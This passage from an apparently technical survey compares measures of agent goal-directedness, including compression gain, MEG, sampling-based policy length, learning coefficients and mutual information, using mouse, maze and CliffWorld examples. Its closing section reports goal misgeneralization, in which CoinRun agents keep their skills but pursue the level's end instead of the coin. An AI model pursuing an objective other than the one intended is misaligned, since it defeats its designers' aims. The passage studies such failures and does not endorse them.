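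In the gridworld, the frame includes the balloons, the contexts, the equal prior weights and the decision to treat the triangle's moves as its outputs. The circling example shows that removing one input from the device can reverse a verdict. Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument, without defining a frame mathematically or proving their claim. Their argument doesn't imply that every frame is equally good. They suggest that observers could choose frames by how well they predict or explain a system, as Dennett's intentional stance would recommend, but leave that to future work. Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another, but nobody has a similar rule for converting a compression gain from one rival to another.

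Some researchers look for a criterion inside the system instead. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes that an agent must transform the information it receives irreversibly, and that this transformation must be able to adapt over time. This condition is meant to be necessary but not sufficient. A trained policy that always makes the same move in the same maze cell would seem to fail it, even if the policy heads straight for the exit, so the condition measures something other than how well a goal explains behaviour.

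### Questions a relative measure can answer

A relative measure can reject a specific rival model. Random moves have at most one chance in 2^k of producing a spurious gain of k bits, and the same limit holds for moves that the device mixture generated. For the blue path, the agent's advantage is 11.5 nats, or 16.6 bits, so the device mixture would produce an advantage that large at most once in 98,000 records. The limit doesn't hold for a path that somebody picked because it looked purposeful, as the experimenter did in the gridworld.

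The comparison can also rank systems if the analyst uses the same goals, goal-free model, inputs and number of moves for each. For example, a researcher could record an agent at several points in training and check whether the goal predicts its moves increasingly well relative to the reactive rules. The ranking may change with a different goal-free model, so it is worth using at least two, such as uniform guessing and an imitator that learns from the same record. If the goal beats only uniform guessing, the agent's behaviour is regular but may not need a goal to explain it. If the goal also beats an imitator with the same inputs, it predicts moves that the imitator has not yet had enough data to learn.

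## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Uniform guessing is the weakest of these rivals, but MacDermott and colleagues keep it and concentrate on how to turn a goal into predictions. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance they can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it optimises a given utility function. The utility function is the sum of the rewards in an episode. It can be anything a computer can evaluate, including a neural network, and MEG does not penalise complexity.

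### The mouse and the cheese

A utility function doesn't specify how an imperfect agent will behave. MEG fills the gap with the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most random probability distribution that meets a requirement, because any other choice adds an assumption. Here the requirement is a level of expected utility. For every level that some policy can reach, MEG takes the most random policy that reaches it. Together these model policies cover every degree of competence, and the score uses whichever one predicts the agent best:

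MEG_U(π) = max over model policies m of E_π[ Σ (log m(d | s) − log(1/n)) ].

The sum runs over the decisions d in an episode, s is what the agent observes before each decision, and n is the number of available actions.

In MacDermott and colleagues' running example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it or away from it. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

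Other policies also earn 0.6. For example, a mouse could always get the cheese on the left and get it 60 percent of the time on the right. The most random policy that earns 0.6 is the one that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 on both sides, so MEG uses it as the model. The average log probability of the first mouse's moves under this model is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50,

compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for uniform guessing. The difference is a score of 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

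Both scores are savings in code length. Encoding the mouse's moves over 100 trials takes 100 bits under uniform guessing and 72 bits under the model. The saving of 28 bits is 100 times 0.19 nats, converted to bits. For the mouse that never errs, the saving is the full 100 bits.

The uneven mouse also scores 0.19, although its moves are easier to predict. A model fitted separately to its behaviour on each side would predict its moves better than uniform guessing by 0.36 nats per trial. The MEG score is lower because it counts only the predictability that the utility function accounts for.

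### Only the return matters

In a Markov decision process, the most random policy for a given expected utility is a softmax policy. Its Q differs slightly from the one Ramachandran and Amir use, because it assumes that the agent will keep choosing by the same softmax rule, while theirs assumes that the agent will act optimally from the next step on.

The log probability of an action under this policy is βQ minus the logarithm of a normalising constant. When we add these up over an episode, each normalising term after the first cancels, much as the potentials cancel in reward shaping. What remains is

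MEG_U(π) = max over β of [βu − F(β)] + Σ log n,

where u is the agent's expected utility and F(β) is the normalising term for the first decision. The agent's policy enters only through u, so two agents with the same average return get the same score, whatever route they take to it. The score is zero when u equals the return of random moves, and it can only rise as u moves away from that value in either direction.

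Fitting β makes the score independent of the scale of the utility function. If every reward doubles, the best β halves and the model policy stays the same. If β is fixed at 1, the scale affects the score. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utility improves the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, as MacDermott and colleagues report. For the mouse that gets it 80 percent of the time, doubling lowers the average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than uniform guessing.

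The best β can also be negative, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. They also offer a signed version, which multiplies the score by −1 for any policy that does worse than random. The unsigned score is suitable for finding systems that consistently push a variable in either direction, but identifying an agent's goal requires the sign, for the same reason that the maze estimator needed a cap on the error rate.

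### Computing the score

The algorithm for a known utility function alternates between two steps. One is soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last decision. The last Q is the expected reward of the final step, and each earlier one is

Q_t = E[ r_t + (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_{t+1}) ],

where r_t is the reward at step t and the sum runs over the next actions. The other step adjusts β by a multiple of the agent's expected utility minus the model's. If the agent earns more than the model, β goes up.

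At β = 0, the model's average reward is 0, while the mouse's is 0.6. A step size of 1 therefore raises β to 0.6, where the model's average reward is 0.54. The next two steps raise β to 0.66 and 0.68, and it converges to ln 2 ≈ 0.693, where the model's reward matches the mouse's. The objective is concave in β, so the search can't get stuck at a lower peak. If the mouse never errs, β grows without bound, but the score still converges and is within 0.003 of its limit at β = 3.

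When the utility function is unknown, an analyst picks a family of candidate functions, and the score is the highest MEG of any function in the family. If a neural network represents the family, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with β. In a gridworld, this raises the utility of squares that the agent visits more often than the model predicts and lowers the utility of squares it visits less often. The published algorithm omits a factor of β from the derivative, so its steps go in the wrong direction if β becomes negative. Network training can stop at a local maximum, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

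Both algorithms require running, or at least simulating, other policies in the environment, because the model's reward depends on where its own actions would lead. An analyst who has only a recording of the agent can't compute MEG.

An analyst who can simulate the environment but has only recordings of the agent can replace the expectation over π with an average over the recorded episodes. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, which is correct for a fixed model policy, but choosing the best β on the same recordings biases it upwards. A mouse that moves at random should score zero, but fitting β gives it a total score of about half a nat, however long the record is. Each additional fitted parameter can add about another half nat, so a utility function with a free value for each of 40 squares could give the same mouse a score of up to about 20 nats.

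### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 gridworld. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, there is a 0.3 probability that wind carries it one square further up than intended. It gets a reward of 10 for each step on the goal square, −10 for each step on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. They represented the unknown utility function with a network that has one hidden layer of 256 units and assigns a value to each square.

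One experiment tested optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four, along the top row and down the back column. Scores are in nats per episode, and the unknown-utility scores are averages over several training runs.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
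| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the known-utility score falls because more policies do well on easier tasks, which makes success weaker evidence that it was deliberate. That explanation doesn't fit the rise from 16.8 to 18.9 at the end. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it also does well on a narrower reward given only for those squares, and few other policies do.

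The first row shows how much the network search can underestimate the unknown-utility score. The true reward is itself a function of the square, and a network of that size should be able to represent it closely, so the score should be at least about 37.8, but the search found 34.3.

The other experiment used agents with an error rate ε between 0.1 and 0.9.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
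|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should, but the known-utility score falls extremely fast. It is 37.8 for an agent that always makes the best move and 2.4 for one that makes it at least nine times in ten. At the same error rate, the unknown-utility score is eleven times as high as the known-utility score.

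### Where the extra 24 nats come from

This gap probably comes from the pattern of the agent's errors. An epsilon-greedy agent errs as often beside the cliff as in safe squares, whereas a softmax agent with the same poor return rarely errs beside the cliff and has to err often nearly everywhere else. A hidden goal can't explain the gap, because the experimenters built the agent by adding random errors to a policy that is optimal for the environment's reward.

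In a smaller example of this effect, an agent makes two choices, each between a right and a wrong option. The wrong option loses 10 in one choice and 1 in the other, and the agent picks it 10 percent of the time in both, for an expected loss of 1.1. The softmax model with the same expected loss errs 7 percent of the time when the loss is 10 and 43 percent of the time when it is 1. It predicts the agent's choices 0.46 nats better than uniform guessing. If we replace the utility function with one in which both errors lose the same amount, the model errs 10 percent of the time in both choices and predicts 0.74 nats better than uniform guessing. The new utility function predicts better because it matches the agent's error rates, even though it misstates the losses.

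In CliffWorld the network can do much the same by giving the cliff a smaller penalty than it really has. Suppose the agent has four moves and 37.8 nats is close to the maximum for an episode. A perfect predictor of the agent with ε = 0.1 would then save roughly 26 to 28 nats, depending on whether the random pick can include the best move. The network's 26.1 nats is nearly all of that, so its utility function almost fully describes the policy.

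A large gap between the two scores can therefore mean that the agent pursues something other than the stated reward, or only that its errors don't follow the softmax rule. An analyst can tell these apart by also scoring the stated reward under an epsilon-greedy model. Specifying which of the two error models is used takes one bit. If the gap mostly disappears, there is no need to look for another goal.

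### Adding a charge for the utility function

MEG leaves out the first part of the two-part code, the length L(U) of the utility function. With that charge, the gain over N episodes in bits is

G_N(π) = max over U of [ N × MEG_U(π) / 0.693 − L(U) ].

The description length is counted only once, while the number of bits saved grows with N. The gain per episode therefore approaches MEG as more episodes are recorded. MEG is the long-run rate at which the best available goal saves bits compared with uniform guessing.

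Counting the bits needed to describe a goal changes which goal best explains a finite record. In the experiment with ε = 0.1, the network's utility function saves 34 more bits per episode than the environment's reward, but listing its values for 40 squares at 8 bits each takes 320 bits. If describing the environment's reward takes no bits, the network's utility function becomes the better explanation only from the tenth episode. With 32-bit values, it takes 38 episodes.

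The result differs for the optimal policy for four goal squares, where the unknown utility saves about 24 more bits per episode. The explanation given by MacDermott and colleagues implies that a reward on the nearer squares alone does about as well. If so, specifying that reward takes only 4 more bits, one for whether each goal square still counts, and the first episode saves more than that. With a penalty for description length, the estimator would therefore use the narrower goal from the first episode, but would add the 40-number description of the agent's errors only once there was enough data to support it.

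MEG has no penalty for complex utility functions, which also affects how it treats intermediate steps towards a goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variables, the agent scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. They conclude that an agent that is goal-directed towards next week's state must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's, so a short record of behaviour can reveal a distant goal. The proof gives each intermediate state a utility equal to the expected utility of the target from that state. In a 64-cell maze where the target is being at the exit at step 40, the equivalent utility at step 20 is a table with one number per cell. MEG never scores the exit higher than the table, whereas a complexity penalty would favour the exit.

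### Leaving out the agent's own actions

MacDermott and colleagues choose which variables the utility function may depend on, called the target variables, to exclude rewards that just copy the policy. If the target variables are the squares the agent visits, and not its actions, the function can't directly reward each move. In a footnote, they mention penalizing complex utility functions as the alternative.

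The maze shows how much protection the choice of variables gives. Suppose the maze has no exit and an agent walks back and forth forever between two neighbouring corridor cells, each with walls on two sides.

| What the utility function may depend on | Bits saved per move |
|---|---|
| The agent's moves | 2 |
| The whole sequence of cells visited | 2 |
| A value for each cell, added up over the episode | 0.42 |

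The second row gives no protection, because the sequence of cells reveals each move, so a utility function that rewards only the right sequence amounts to a policy-copying reward. In the third row, the best utility function makes both cells equally attractive and all others unattractive. Under the model, the agent then stays within the two cells, but pushing against either wall does that as well as pacing does, so each actual move has a probability of one third. The protection therefore comes mostly from requiring the utility to be a sum over cells. The published algorithm has this requirement, but the general definition of MEG allows any function of the target variables.

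Even a sum over cells can give an aimless agent a full score. An agent that pushes forever against the only wall of a three-way junction saves 2 bits a move, because no other move would keep it in that cell. In a dead end, the same behavior saves only 0.42 bits a move, because three moves would keep the agent there.

Penalizing a reward for its description length fails in other circumstances. After a hundred visits to each of the 63 cells, a reward that copies an arbitrary table of moves has saved 12,600 bits against a penalty of 126, so its score is almost the maximum. The problem is worse for the pacing agent, because naming the passage it walks through takes 6 bits, and three moves save that much. The cause is the uniform guessing baseline. A goal-free model that learned each move on the first visit would use the same 126 bits, so the copying reward would gain nothing over it.

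An estimator can use both safeguards. Restricting the variables works for records of any length, but the analyst must know which variables matter. Penalizing length does not require this knowledge, but it works over long records only if the rival can learn.

Measuring MEG with too few target variables can hide a real preference. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. In one grid, two routes were equally short, but one had a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. In another grid with a useless key, 75 percent of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. If the goal square were the only target, those moves would count as noise under MEG. If the model would otherwise choose evenly between the two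 routes, adding the key as a target would save about 0.09 bits per run. Even if mentioning the key added only 3 bits to the description, it would take more than 30 runs to save that many.

MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to a neural network's hidden states, which could reveal goals that outward variables miss. But this might allow copying rewards again. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information out of a network's internal activity, and recovered the agent's planned moves. A utility function that depended on both the hidden states and the resulting position could simply reward the agent whenever it carried out its plan.

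### Performance and capability

Because the known-utility score depends only on the return, a low score may mean that the agent doesn't pursue the goal or that it isn't able to. Everitt, who also worked on MEG, makes this criticism with other colleagues. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures, MEG among them, fail to separate the two. They propose the ratio

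GD = (agent's return − random return) / (best return possible with the agent's capabilities − random return).

A mouse with a perfect sense of smell that gets the cheese 80 percent of the time has a GD of 0.6. A second mouse always follows its nose, but its nose points the right way only 80 percent of the time. Its GD is 1, because no mouse with that nose could do better. MEG gives both mice 0.19 if the analyst treats the cheese's true position as what the mouse observes. But MEG conditions on the agent's observations, so an analyst who knows about the bad nose can treat the smell as the observation instead, and the second mouse then scores the full 0.69. This works for limits on perception, but not for an agent that sees everything and can't plan far enough ahead.

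To estimate capabilities, Everitt and colleagues test language models on parts of a task separately. In one task, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using noisy height measurements. Another test measures how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block, and a simulation calculates how tall a tower that accuracy would allow. Most of the models they queried in March and April 2025 performed worse than their estimated capabilities allowed, often because they took too few measurements. GD is signed, so it is negative for an agent that does worse than random. But it is a ratio of returns that isn't derived from a code length, and it requires a known goal and a task that divides cleanly into parts.

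*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects to the definition of MEG. In one example there is no cheese, so every policy is optimal and wandering looks the same as searching. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG handles both cases, because when every policy has the same expected utility, the only model policy is the uniform one and the score is exactly zero. The paper replies that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. That is true but harmless, because a score of zero nats always means that the goal does not help predict the behaviour.

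Its objection about granularity is stronger. Nobody can tell from a mouse's path whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. MEG gives candidate goals the same score when they predict the same moves, and it gives a higher score to a narrower goal that still fits, as it did with the nearer goal squares in CliffWorld. Penalizing longer goal descriptions would break some of these ties, but how it broke them would depend on the language the analyst chose.

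The paper also objects that MEG assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the standard methods for solving such games take time that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An analyst can avoid solving the game by recording the other mouse's policy and treating it as part of the environment. The score then measures how well the goal explains the first mouse's behaviour against that rival, and it can change if the rival changes.

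## How compressible a policy is once the reward is given

The "length of a policy" can mean three things. A policy's *own length* is the number of bits needed to write down exactly what the agent does. The *minimum length* is the length of the shortest policy that earns at least as much reward as the agent's. The *remainder* is the number of extra bits needed to specify the agent's policy given its reward and a planner. Kosoy's formula subtracts the length of a goal from the minimum length. A comparison with a goal-free model uses the own length and the remainder.

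The three can differ widely. In an open eight-by-eight room with the exit in the top right corner, up and right are equally good moves in 49 cells. Suppose a coin toss decides the agent's move in each of those cells. The rule "go up, or right if there is a wall above" does just as well, and specifying its ordered pair of moves takes less than 4 bits. The figures below are in bits and assume a goal-free language that includes tables of moves and two-move rules like this one.

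| Agent | Own length | Minimum length | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the best move in every cell of the 64-cell maze | 126 | 126 | 0 |
| Goes to the exit of the open room, with 49 coin tosses | 126 | about 4 | 49 |

In the open room, the goal and the remainder take 55 bits together, 71 fewer than the table. The agent gets no credit for this under Kosoy's formula, because the shortest equally good policy takes 4 bits and the goal takes 6, so the difference is negative. Much of the saving comes from the table being an inefficient code. A code that first specifies that the agent only moves up or right takes about 66 bits, which reduces the saving to 11. If the policy's own length were measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the planner's length would cap the saving, as it caps Kosoy's score.

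### Measuring rarity by drawing policies

An analyst can draw policies at random and find the share p that do at least as well as the agent. The quantity −log₂ p then measures, in bits, how much of the agent's policy its performance depends on. This avoids having to search every program for the shortest one that matches the agent, which is impossible.

Suppose an agent in the maze starts ten forced moves from its goal and gets there in ten steps. A random table does the same only if it has the right move in each of the ten cells on the route, so about one table in a million (4¹⁰) succeeds. That is 20 bits, and subtracting the 6 bits needed to name the goal leaves 14. With a goal three moves away, one table in 64 succeeds, which is 6 bits, so subtracting the 6 for the goal leaves nothing. A policy-copying reward for the ten-move route also leaves nothing, because listing the ten moves takes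 20 bits.

Each random table takes 126 bits to write, but the estimate is 20 bits because 53 of its 63 cells don't matter. *Generating behavioral acts of predetermined apparent complexity* (Olifer, 2017) proposes the same kind of correction for recorded behaviour. It takes the average length of all acceptable versions of a behaviour and subtracts the logarithm of how many there are. The maze has 4⁵³ acceptable tables, so the corrected length is 126 − 106 = 20 bits.

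For a fixed goal and prior, Kosoy's score depends on the share of policies that do at least as well as the agent's, with more weight on short programs. If the sampling distribution gives a policy of length L a probability of 2^(−L), this share is at least the weight of the shortest such policy. The estimate, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share, therefore can't exceed that policy's length in the chosen language. It can be much lower if many policies do equally well.

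Changing the distribution can greatly change the result. If the ten-move route is a straight corridor to the right and the language has a 2-bit program for "always move right", the policy's minimum length is at most 2 bits, so describing the goal takes more bits than it saves. Under a uniform distribution over tables, the policy's length is still 20 bits.

Random tables also measure competence coarsely. In a maze without loops, a table that leaves the direct route never reaches the goal, because it can only rejoin the route at the cell where it left, and there it repeats the same wrong move. When the start is ten moves from the goal, every table therefore earns either 0.39 or nothing. An agent that averages 0.2 gets the same 20 bits as a perfect one, because only a table that earns 0.39 can match it.

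### A precedent that draws environments

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, used random programs as environments to approximate Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which gives simpler environments more weight. They drew the programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random numbers, and they discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. A program's chance of being drawn halves with each extra bit, so the sampling favors simpler environments without computing K. An earlier test that computed a complexity by brute force needed over two trillion program runs for a single 15-symbol program.

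Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. Over episodes of 100,000 cycles, a random agent scored zero, and the others ranked in the expected order, from one that only averaged the reward of each action up to an approximation of AIXI. Minor changes to the language the programs were written in, such as the number of symbols on the tape, did not change the results qualitatively. Legg and Hutter had warned in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents.

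An average reward across environments can be estimated fairly well from 10,000 samples because ordinary draws contribute most of it. Estimating a minimum length by sampling policies is harder because only the rare successes count. The time limit on environment programs can also be applied to policies. Comparing two agents on the same sample of programs reduces noise, and an analyst could likewise compare two agents with the same sample of random policies.

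### When equal performance is too rare to sample

In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) used random sampling to measure how hard five standard control tasks are. They drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of three small network designs and ran every network for 20 episodes without training. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, over 3 percent of the simplest networks solved the task, so specifying a solution under this distribution takes at most about 5 bits. Even an agent that balances the pole perfectly would therefore show no compression gain unless its goal took less than about 5 bits to state.

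In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, a score of −110 counts as solving the task, and the best random network averaged −120. With no successes in 10,000 draws, the true share of successful networks is probably below 3 in 10,000, which means at least 12 bits. The sample sets no upper limit, so the figure could be 13 bits or 1,000. In a version of the task with continuous control, the best network with two hidden layers scored 96, above the threshold of 90, while the best linear network scored 0. Adding a constant input to each unit of the larger network lowered its best score to 74. The task was the same each time, so these differences come from the choice of distribution over networks and some luck in the draws.

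Getting one success takes 1/p draws on average, where p is the chance that a random policy table succeeds. Finding the ten-move maze route takes about a million draws, which is feasible, but matching the agent's move in all 63 cells takes about 10³⁸. An analyst can split a rare event into more common ones by estimating the share of tables that get five moves along the route, then the share of those that complete it. Each share is about one in a thousand. The reward can't identify the tables that get halfway, because even a table that stops one move short earns nothing. The analyst therefore has to supply a measure of progress, and a poor one can make the search miss other ways of succeeding.

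Random sampling is infeasible for trained neural networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) starts from the trained weights and estimates the volume of the region around them in which the network behaves in nearly the same way. The method picks a random direction, moves the weights along it until the behaviour has changed by a set amount, and records the distance r. With n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ. A few very flat directions dominate this average, and ordinary sampling misses them, so the plain estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose use gradient information to sample flat directions more often, then correct for this oversampling.

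For Pythia 31M, a small language model, one estimate of the chance of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of its behaviour from the initial distribution is about 1 in 10^(360 million), or about 1.2 billion bits. Storing its 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes only about 1 billion bits. Either the estimated bit count is still far too high or the initial distribution is a poor code for trained weights. The remaining error probably makes the region of similar networks look too small, and so the network too complex. Using such an estimate for the policy would therefore overstate a compression gain.

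The method estimates the policy's own length if the region contains networks that behave like the original, and a length closer to the minimum if it contains networks that perform as well as the original. But Scherlis and Belrose count only networks that can be reached in a straight line from the original without leaving the region, so a shorter policy that solves the task in another way would not count. Their experiments used language models and other networks, not reinforcement learning agents.

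### Policies as compressed programs

Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, directly compared the length of policies with their reward. Each world was a row of 21 cells containing 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule updated each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. An agent occupied one cell, saw three bits, and could move and change the cell's content. Its reward was higher when more 1s were near it.

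One experiment tested 1,900 random programs of up to 20 instructions, written in a language that has only six different instructions. Each program was stripped of redundant instructions and compressed with a Lempel–Ziv compressor, and the policy ran for 300 steps in each of four worlds. Longer policies were hardly better on average. When each policy started in a fresh world, the correlation between length and reward was between 0.03 and 0.17. Allowing longer programs raised the best score found, but only up to a point. In each world, the shortest program to reach the best score had a compressed length between 3 and 11, on a scale from 0 to 20.

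The length of the shortest best policy was unreliable. In the world with rule 110, it was 3 units when each policy started in a fresh world and 7 when each policy inherited the world the previous one left behind. Increasing the inherited-world sample to 9,500 policies raised it to 15, because the search found a better policy that was also longer. A unit is about 2.6 bits, so the larger sample added about 20 bits.

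He therefore also counted how many draws it takes to have an even chance of coming close to the best reward, and took the base-2 logarithm. He proves that when the draws favour short programs, an exact match takes at most about 2^L draws, where L is the length of the shortest best policy. This bound links the sampling estimate to the minimum length. He judged these figures more stable, especially when a policy could fall 5 or 10 percent short of the best. With a 10 percent tolerance, the estimate for rule 110 still rose from 7.7 to 10.0 bits when the sample grew, and with a 25 percent tolerance it rose from 3.1 to 8.9. He points out that small samples give estimates that are too low because they are unlikely to contain the best policies.

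Hernández-Orallo was measuring the difficulty of environments, so he didn't subtract the length of the reward. The reward formula was the same in all four worlds, so subtracting its length would have lowered all four results equally.

### Writing down a trained policy

A trained agent's policy usually exists only as a network, but an analyst can look for a shorter description, for example by training a small decision tree or short program to copy the network's choices. The combined length of the tree and a list of the cells where it disagrees with the network, with the network's move in each, is an upper bound on the length of the network's policy. If the tree gets three of the 63 maze cells wrong, the list takes about 20 bits. If the analyst omits the list and checks only that the tree earns as much reward as the network, the tree's length is an upper bound on the minimum length of a policy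 that earns that reward.

A tree can describe the rule for the open room in a single test. In the maze, the best moves depend on walls all over the map, so a tree that tests the agent's row and column has to list the move for nearly every cell. A large tree therefore shows that the agent's choices have no short explanation in terms of the features the tree can test, but the agent may still have a goal.

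Pruning removes weights from the network as long as its behaviour or its return stays nearly the same. A maze policy with 64 inputs, 16 hidden units and 4 outputs has 1,108 weights. If 100 remain after pruning, storing their values at 8 bits each takes 800 bits, and recording which weights remain takes another 480. The total of 1,280 bits is ten times the length of the table, even though pruning removed nine tenths of the weights.

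Neither method accounts for the fact that a training program can regenerate the network. Suppose 50,000 bytes of code and a 100-byte reward train a chess network that takes a billion bytes to store. If training is deterministic, the code, the reward and a random seed reproduce the network exactly, so its shortest description is at most slightly more than 50,000 bytes. Once the code and the reward are given, only the seed remains to be specified. The same would be true of a failed training run whose agent played illegal moves, so the remaining length is informative only relative to a planner that pursues the reward competently.

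*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) ties a policy's complexity to the reward through regret, which is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible. Around a trained policy, the volume of weights whose regret is within c of that policy's shrinks roughly like c^λ as c gets smaller, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. Halving c therefore adds about λ bits to the policy's description. The coefficient λ is half the number of weights if no direction in weight space is redundant, and lower otherwise.

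The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. It gives each policy a score of roughly nG + λ log n, where G is the regret, λ measures the policy's complexity, n is the amount of experience, and lower scores are better. A policy with G = 0.2 and λ = 10 scores better than one with G = 0.1 and λ = 30 until n reaches about 1,460. In a gridworld test of the prediction, a piece of cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top left region whether or not the cheese was there, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose.

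This is evidence that λ tracks something real in reinforcement learning agents, but λ is a rate, not a description length, so two policies with the same λ can occupy regions of very different sizes. λ also measures complexity with respect to the training reward, so it doesn't show that a much simpler goal, reaching the top left corner, described the agent well in the middle stage.

### Information per move

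The mutual information between states and actions is easier to estimate, because it needs only a record of what the agent saw and did. It is

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S),

where H(A) is the average number of bits needed to encode an action without seeing the state, and H(A | S) is the number needed after seeing it. It measures how much the agent's choice depends on the state. If the open-room agent with its coin-toss table visits all 63 cells equally often, it uses 1 bit per move, because it moves up about half the time and the cell determines when. An agent that tosses a new coin on every visit to the 49 cells does as well with only 0.22 bits per move. The lowest mutual information that achieves a given return is therefore a per-move counterpart of the minimum length.

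This measure captures very little about goals, though. In the maze, a table filled in by coin tosses scores nearly 2 bits per move, as much as an agent that always heads for the exit. An agent that walks down a straight corridor to its goal scores zero. Because the measure is an average per move, tables for 64 cells and 1,024 cells can also get the same score.

Compressing a recording of the agent's actions can make a simple policy look complex. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of an environment that shows random bits and rewards the agent for repeating them. The actions can't be compressed, but the policy is very simple. General-purpose compressors are also too crude for small policies. Olifer found that gzip needed 35 bytes, or 280 bits, for a file of 1,024 zero bytes. Those 280 bits are more than twice the length of the whole maze table.

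### The agent that always does the same thing

Some alignment researchers argue that short descriptions are a mark of goal-directed policies, because a goal such as "reach the exit" stays the same length as the maze grows, while a table of moves gets longer. However, a policy that always takes the same action has about the shortest description possible, and few people would call it goal-directed.

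The argument is consistent with Kosoy's definition, under which a policy with a short program can't have a high score, because the argument concerns a policy's length given a planner and the definition concerns its length without one. A goal-seeking policy is short given a planner, so its remainder is small, but it may be long without one. An agent that always moves left is short either way. Its program is 2 bits long, so a goal can shorten it by at most 2 bits.

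One proposed fix is to count only goals that concern the world outside the agent's own output, which would rule out "move left" as a goal. This can still treat an agent that pushes against a wall forever as goal-directed, as can letting MEG's utility function depend only on the cells visited. Another reply is that the agent does nothing to ensure it can keep moving left if something gets in its way. Testing this requires changing the environment and watching what the agent does.

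A sampling estimator can handle this case by drawing policies from a better distribution than uniform random tables, which make moving left in ten cells in a row as rare as finding a hidden exit. Suppose that half of the draws are instead policies that take one action everywhere, chosen evenly among the four. "Always left" then has a probability of at least one in eight, so it gets at most 3 bits under any reward. The estimate for an agent that follows a winding ten-move route rises only from 20 bits to 21.

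## Tests on agents whose objective is known

Testing whether a score measures goal-directedness requires agents whose goals are already known. An experimenter can script an agent's moves, as Orseau and colleagues did, which makes the goal certain but the agent unlike one that has learned. Agents trained on a reward and language models given instructions are more realistic, but the trained agents may have learned something other than the reward, and the language models may not follow their instructions.

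*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which would leave nothing to check a score against. An estimator of compression gain can still pass a more modest test, which is whether the goal it selects predicts the agent's behavior in situations that the analyst didn't use to select that goal.

### What an agent learns from its reward

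Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and there is no other reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The networks trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

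Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different objective. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead.

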